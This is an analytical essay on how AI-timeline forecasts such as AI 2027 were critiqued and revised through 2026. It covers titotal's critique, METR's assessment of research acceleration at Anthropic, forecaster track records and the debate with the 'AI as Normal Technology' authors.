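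Titotal's critique also contained an error, accusing the AI 2027 team of leaving a RE-Bench setting out of their write-up. Titotal withdrew the accusation and apologised when the team showed where the setting was.

The authors were right about the ceiling but had less to say in defense of the RE-Bench step as a whole. They basically agreed that it had no point and blamed time pressure. One objection about the gaps, raised in the forum discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, was that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply pointed out that earlier benchmarks had more obviously been far from what a superhuman coder would need. Dropping RE-Bench did not resolve this disagreement, and the next model kept an optional allowance for gaps.

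### Planning a life around 2027

Titotal was angriest about the presentation, arguing that AI 2027 had attached weak modelling to a gripping story and that people were making serious life decisions because of it. Nearly a million people had visited the website within weeks, and they saw detailed appendices, elaborate charts and a list of distinguished reviewers. None of the authors had a median forecast as early as 2027. Titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and wanted models to have strong theory or a good record against existing data before anyone acted on them.

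The authors pointed to the website's front page, where they had called the story a best guess and compared it to the US military's war games about Taiwan. Officers who have rehearsed such a war are less likely to be surprised by it, even though nobody can predict exactly how it would go.

This is a good defence of the story, which explores how a company and two governments might react to very capable AI. A war game can be useful whether the war is two years away or twenty, and its designers do not need a simulation to show that the chosen year is likely. The defence works less well for the timelines model, which is the simulation Titotal was criticising.

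AI 2027's other defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, with or without a model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the next few decades, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will not matter soon. Lifland argued that using a flawed model together with judgement is better than using judgement alone.

Titotal's own critique is some of the best evidence for this, because titotal could find a nine-month error in published code but not in a hunch. However, the episode also shows the danger of trusting a model's output. Lifland's settings gave a median of December 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, but he suspected that the model had missed things and gave 2030 as his own median. A reader who saw only the chart would have missed that adjustment. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he said that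 the later date now looked more right.

The size of the corrections also matters for Lifland's law student. A three-year degree begun in 2025 would end in 2028. The errors could have changed the decision of a student who would enrol if the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were 30%, but not if it were 55%.

The authors accepted some blame for the presentation. The timelines forecast had no prominent warning about how much it relied on guesswork. Lifland said in the online discussion that he hesitated to add one because readers outside his intellectual community might then dismiss the model as useless, and he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. The authors later added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. In November 2025 they added another, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were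 later. The second notice was especially useful because most readers would take the year in a title to be the authors' central estimate. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped focus more attention on the date than the authors expected.

### The case for using a flawed model

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted many of titotal's technical points. He agreed that the model should have had more uncertainty, that the argument about release dates pointed the wrong way, and that the backwards test had exposed a real problem. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast of AI to the standards of physics. He argued that people can't put off their decisions until evidence of that standard exists, so they should use the best estimate they have. In his view, the criticisms changed the dates and probabilities but left the fundamental findings intact.

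This defense is reasonable if the main finding is that AI might soon speed up its own development. But the model was built to estimate when this would happen. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the timing was what everyone was there to discuss, and that even a year or two could matter.

Mowshowitz also noticed a problem that titotal had mentioned but not pursued. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought six weeks, a difference of a factor of 80. Yet both chose about half a month for the intermediate target in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Mowshowitz asked how these views fit together. If two people who built the model together disagree this much about what a superhuman coder requires, better measurements of time horizons can't settle when one will arrive.

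The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that the system was working, since an expert had just reviewed the model in public and the authors were fixing it. Public review did work here, but late, since titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and examined it only because it kept spreading. Journal reviewers might have caught the bug before a million people saw the results, but they would have taken months. A less popular model might never get a public review as thorough as titotal's.

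Some readers accepted the technical criticism but still defended acting on the forecast. They argued that doing nothing is also a bet, and that most people respond too little to AI. Someone who saves less for a few years or delays having children can usually recover if AI takes longer than expected. People who work on AI policy may have no plan that suits every timeline, because someone expecting AGI in three years should seek influence now, while someone expecting it in thirty should build expertise first.

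These arguments support taking early dates seriously, which requires only that the chance is not tiny. Large commitments depend on a particular probability, which the arguments do not support. One commenter was about right that the forecast gave good reason not to dismiss AGI in 2027 but much weaker reason to move a large share of charitable money towards preparing for it. The same commenter worried that forecasts of early dates could worsen relations between the United States and China. Policy advocates may also lose credibility they need later if a warning proves premature.

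### A new model in December 2025

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, which has to replace a company's programmers but does not have to match 30 sped-up copies of each of them. As in the old model, time horizons grow with "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. The new model calculates that growth less crudely, and a slowdown in spending on chips pushes its forecasts later.

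AI Futures Project also compared the old time-horizon method with the new model, using Lifland's central settings and the superexponential curve in both. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for these reasons:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for various settings | 1 year |
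| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Researchers need computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The bug that titotal exposed explains part of the two-year item, but most of the five-year shift came from changes other than fixing the errors titotal identified. The size of the shift still shows that titotal was right to call the old model unreliable. The new model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the median date from the old time-horizon method.

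AI 2027 kept the disputed curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon requires a fixed fraction of the effective compute that the previous doubling needed. Lifland's central value for this fraction is 0.92, and he gives about a 90% chance that it is below 1. The next table shows how much the choice of fraction matters, counting the compute for the first doubling as one unit and again starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes.

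| Compute needed, relative to the previous doubling | Units to reach a ten-year horizon | Units to reach an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16.3 | Never reached |
| 0.99 | 15.1 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 4.9 | 5 |

A fraction of 0.99 is technically superexponential but hardly differs from a steady trend. At 0.80, the same target needs less than a third as many units, where a unit is a fixed number of tenfold increases in effective compute. Kokotajlo reported that switching from his preferred curve to a steady exponential moved his Automated Coder date five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. The new model handles this uncertainty much better than the old one because it varies the fraction between runs and lets visitors to its website choose their own, but it still has no data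 that could show which value is right.

The later stages have a similar feature. Once AI has automated coding, the model follows its "research taste", meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from them. Suppose that each tenfold improvement in software multiplies research output by 10^M, and that achieving it requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If R is the accumulated research, then

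growth of R is proportional to R^(M/β)

When M is larger than β, each doubling of R takes less time than the last (13% less if M/β is 1.2, for example), and progress explodes. When M is smaller than β, progress slows down unless the company adds more chips.

The authors estimate M from how much better top researchers are than typical ones and how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. They set β from the history of AI research. With Lifland's central settings, research taste alone doesn't cause an explosion, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the previous one. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. The result depends on quantities that the authors can measure only indirectly.

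### From time horizons to coding uplift

Kokotajlo was already uneasy about relying on METR's trend when the new model came out. He wrote that regular measurements of coding uplift would be a much better basis for a forecast, but that they did not exist. He also feared that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because building and timing long tasks costs so much.

In August 2026 the group switched its preferred method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons as reasons: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, which leads to vastly different dates. Mowshowitz and titotal had raised similar problems a year earlier. Lifland and his coauthors credit neither critic for the change and had their own reasons for wanting a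 new measure, but they concede much of titotal's criticism that the forecast depended heavily on a disputed curve.

The new method estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies and extends that trend. A simple version assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

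| Setting changed | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 40, not 20 | 26 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, not 2 | 33 |
| Doubling time is 10 months, not 5 | 42 |

This better handles the question of what an Automated Coder requires. Doubling the uplift needed adds only about five months, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic's original horizons were more than six doublings apart. The authors expect uplift to be somewhat superexponential too, but say this matters much less because the target is so close.

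The weakness is now in the measurements. METR's second developer trial suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken literally, their gain above 1 had doubled every two months. The authors lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

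Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this would not create a fast trend unless the exaggeration was growing. That isn't quite right, because even a constant bias can change the doubling time a great deal when the first figure is so close to 1. If staff had overstated their speed by the same 20% both times, the true uplift would have risen from 1.04 to 3.3. The gain above 1 would then have doubled 5.8 times in seven months instead of 3.6, making the true trend even faster than the reported one. A bias that grew as staff became more enthusiastic would have the opposite effect.

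The group also extends the trend in AI companies' revenue as a third method. It was surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less reassuring than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same three people chose the settings for all three methods.

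## Since 2024, have critics or new evidence moved the forecasters' dates?

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. The table shows median forecasts, except in the last row, which gives the year when all the authors thought the milestone would probably arrive. Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast is from Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the scenario.

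| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – | Slipped from 2027 while the team was writing |
| Spring 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | The model's date, plus time for what it left out |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
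| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

### Later dates in 2025

Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder. Because an Automated Coder is the easier milestone, the forecast lengthened by more than the difference between the two dates. The new date came about six months after titotal's critique, but most of the gap between the old and new models came from changes other than fixing the errors that critics had found. The change of model best explains the later date, and critics were responsible for part of that change.

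Anyone who took 2027 for the group's median would have thought its forecasts had moved later by much more than they had. In January 2026 the group published an account of how its forecasts had changed, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) extended it three months later. Clarifying that 2027 was not the median did not change any dates. A single most likely year, such as the 2027 in *AI 2027*, can be well before the median. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070. The long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the most likely year.

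### How close was the scenario?

By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo could check part of their *AI 2027* scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | Story | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
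| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Counting from publication in April 2025, the valuation took six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across those, which gave 58–66% of the predicted pace depending on the method, and they summarised this as roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these a worse guide. In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75% because of new data, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

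The grade for time horizons depends on the curve that titotal had questioned. METR's measurements were growing 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the website.

In the story, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

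Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the averages. A more serious problem is that the events of 2025 barely tested the story's most important claim, that AI would greatly speed up its own development. They judged this speedup to be behind the story's schedule, mainly because they now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when writing the story.

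### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their Automated Coder dates about a year and a half earlier. They had switched to METR's TH1.1 measurements and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

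The shorter doubling time mattered more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, so a horizon of one working year was about 11 doublings away. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half would bring the date forward by about 16 months if growth were steady. New data is therefore the best explanation for this move, although some of that data reflected only a change in measurement. TH1.1 shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, largely because of its choice of tasks.

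The group described its August change as slight. Kokotajlo's median was about 27 months away in April and 15 months away in August, only four and a half months later. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave January 2029. The new methods can't explain much of the change, because they gave dates close to those from time horizons. A few more months of fast progress is a more likely reason. The group did not credit any critic.

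### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision was based mainly on work METR staff did inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

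METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

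METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

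Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

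That makes METR's independence important. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other research. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

But METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, its host. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks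 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From "twice as fast" to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's figures give much the same result if AI gets credit for 80% of the extra speed:

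1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.24 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.6 for its high figure of 3. A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained why doubling the pace of AI progress is harder than it sounds. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half the progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work.

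Cotra put this step at roughly four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten times because faster progress would use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Their report gives her estimate only limited support, since developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them. Her estimate also depends on its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, tripling the output would take only about five times as much work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

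Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
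| Keep only runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 simulations meet this condition. They come from the extreme edge of a model that the authors now think was wrong, so they are a poor guide to what a better model would predict. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. The simpler extrapolations are easier to defend, but they rely heavily on information from a single company.

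The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028, a milestone they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, though the group is campaigning for such a slowdown. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and asked for corrections.

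New data is clearly the best explanation for the November move, since the August model would have kept the later dates without it, though not all of the data was new. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. METR was probably influential partly because it confirmed, as an outsider, what Anthropic had been saying about itself.

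### Objections to the acceleration

In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph with several other trend lines. One version, which fits the scores well, has a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay accepted METR's case against a jump with no change in pace, and Mowshowitz later made the same point, citing Anthropic's unreleased models. But that case does not rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The dispute is fairly narrow, because 1.63 lies inside METR's interval and dprkay guessed that the current pace is about double.

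The writer nostalgebraist made a more damaging objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic had no such speed-up then. Its jump in late 2025 may be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, a year later. If so, the faster pace might continue without increasing further.

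METR's results are consistent with this. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times, as one would expect if other companies had sped up earlier. METR suggested that the figure might instead be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Its main answer to nostalgebraist is that the acceleration may have begun for several reasons but now continues mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted the grounds for that judgement, which is the most important gap in the evidence.

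Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings in an explainer but later grew less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training. It also argues that progress in automating AI research is not evidence that AI will soon master every other kind of expert work, which may require data that are hard to collect. This second objection weakens the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI but does not affect the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

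Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. In the contents list of its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the first finding on this subject is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. This does not contradict METR, which studied only Anthropic, but it is a reason not to assume that every leading company is moving twice as fast. Google's position may have changed since then. By 30 November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* had reported that the company attributed Gemini's advances to AI helping to build its own successors.

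People outside the AI Futures Project also changed their views in response to METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped start AI Impacts, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his views too. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

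### Forecasts that were too slow

Cotra had revised a forecast well before METR's assessment. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. By 5 March, she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts, and agents had completed well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

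Going from 12 hours to 100 hours in ten months requires a doubling about every 3.3 months, a little faster than METR's recent trend. Cotra named no critic, and the new model had appeared only weeks before, so new data is again the best explanation. Her forecast will be hard to score because METR's suite at the time could not measure such long horizons reliably.

When Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his forecasts and other people's against events and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress, so the critics had pushed him in the wrong direction. Some of his forecasts were formal predictions for the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

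| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
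| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

The last forecast is from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose results are now on the group's website. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at only 7%. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

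Todd said that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year. The evidence moved him away from the critics who had called him too optimistic.

His review probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 he could already count a forecast for December as too low if AI had passed it, but he could not count one as too high until the year ended. Epoch's repairs to faulty FrontierMath problems also help explain the jump to 94%. Still, several results came before the end of 2025, and the mathematics forecast looks almost 30 years too late. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

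The LEAP panel's long-range dates remain far from the AI Futures Project's. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel's misses on benchmarks give only modest reason to suspect that these dates are too late, because a test score can rise quickly while many jobs still need people. The panel answered about six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so the dates cannot reflect that assessment.

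## What came of the exchange with the normal-technology view?

Most critics of *AI 2027* questioned the calculations behind its dates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University instead doubt that knowing when very capable AI will arrive reveals much about when society will change. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. The timing was a coincidence, but it made the two groups natural opponents.

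### From method to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because research affects the world only after passing through four stages. Narayanan used programming as the example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
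| Products | Coding agents | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to manage agents | People change their habits slowly |
| Adaptation | Every team has its own custom software | Companies, jobs and laws have to change |

The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, and the results were disappointing. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, and to rebuild factories around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this stage has hardly begun for AI, even in programming.

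Risky uses of AI face further delays. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safe before each larger trial on the road. Some faults show up only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars crowding into a parking lot and honking at one another in the middle of the night.

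Narayanan and Kapoor also reject superintelligence as a guide to policy. They doubt that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, and they think people's power comes mostly from their tools, which now include AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not based on similar past events or a precise model. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, it would mainly strengthen a few companies. They prefer "resilience", which means building up many defences across society.

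They called this future their median outcome but attached no dates or probabilities to it, so nobody can compare it directly with a timeline.

### The scenario authors reply

Kokotajlo debated both Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lifland debated Kapoor. In one debate, Kokotajlo conceded that his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" had been mostly wrong about AI's social effects, although it had predicted the technology very well. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress, but not their claim that the effects will be slow.

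A written reply followed in the summer of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, largely the work of Scott Alexander, disputes six claims in this order:

| Narayanan and Kapoor's claim | The reply |
|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace; in one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions |
| AI must learn from slow real-world experience | Teenagers learn to drive in months, so AI could learn from less data too |
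| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | "Size" is also hard to define, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person |
| People can control AI without aligning it (training it to behave as they intend) | This works for weak AI but not for AI far more capable than people |
| AI catastrophe is too speculative to guide policy | In early 2020, so was a COVID pandemic |
| Distant problems can wait | Earlier action would have helped with climate change and antibiotic resistance |

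The reply is most persuasive about AI companies. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and want to use it to speed up their own research, so caution in places like hospitals doesn't slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, may still need 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of people. Their answer is good for medicine and most of the economy but weak on misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2026.

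Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive about what counts as adoption. A survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Alexander had already argued that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is possible, but it doesn't show that such uses are common.

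The driving example is less decisive than it looks. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles pointed out that learners steer correctly without understanding how, so evolution may have given them skills that AI would have to learn from scratch. The dispute is then about how much AI can learn in simulations and apply elsewhere. Erdil and Barnett at Epoch disagreed about the same question.

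### Why they rejected a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he had misidentified what the disagreement was about. For instance, he had argued that evolution did not make people as good as possible at forecasting, but they had said that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology.

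Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, argued in September that a middle position is hard to find because the two sides have different theories of how technology changes society. Someone who combines parts of each may end up with a self-contradictory view. The AI 2027 team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they replied that detailed scenarios make sense only in the AI 2027 team's worldview. They added that comparing AI to electricity is hardly a skeptical view outside Silicon Valley, so readers looking for a moderate position may already have found it in theirs.

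This explains why the debates so often returned to the same arguments, but it also protects their view from evidence. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone believes the theory, because it concerns AI's effects, not its abilities. If those effects take decades, few events in the next several years could count against it. They made one exception in a footnote, where they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

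### Eleven points of agreement

Two months later, both sides signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at which Kapoor, AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until they could all accept it.

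Much of the agreement depends on the definition of "strong AGI", which here means AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply.

| Kind | What both sides signed | Had they disputed it before? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI | Yes; Alexander's reply called AI abnormal already |
| Definition | Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Partly; Narayanan and Kapoor had questioned the idea of superintelligence |
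| Forecast | AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | No, only what this would mean |
| Forecast | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple errands | No, although the scenario put it in 2027 |
| Forecast | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | No |
| Policy | Alignment is unsolved and must not be the only defence | Partly; they disagreed on whether control is enough |
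| Policy | Today's AI must not run critical systems by itself | No |
| Policy | AI companies should be open about safety and accept audits | No |
| Policy | Governments need more expertise in AI | No |
| Policy | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No |
| Policy | A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous | Partly; Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed one |

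The first two points are partly true by definition, since AI that outperforms the best people at nearly everything could hardly be normal. But the first also contains real forecasts. Both sides expected that, until strong AGI arrived, AI would spread fairly gradually, speed up research but not dramatically, and be unable to work alone for long periods. The forecast of gradual spread was the biggest concession by the scenario's authors, who had recently written that AI appeared to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. They added a footnote saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

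They also agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. These medians were two to four years later than the ones they held when *AI 2027* came out, but the authors attributed the change to events and improvements to their model, not to the debates.

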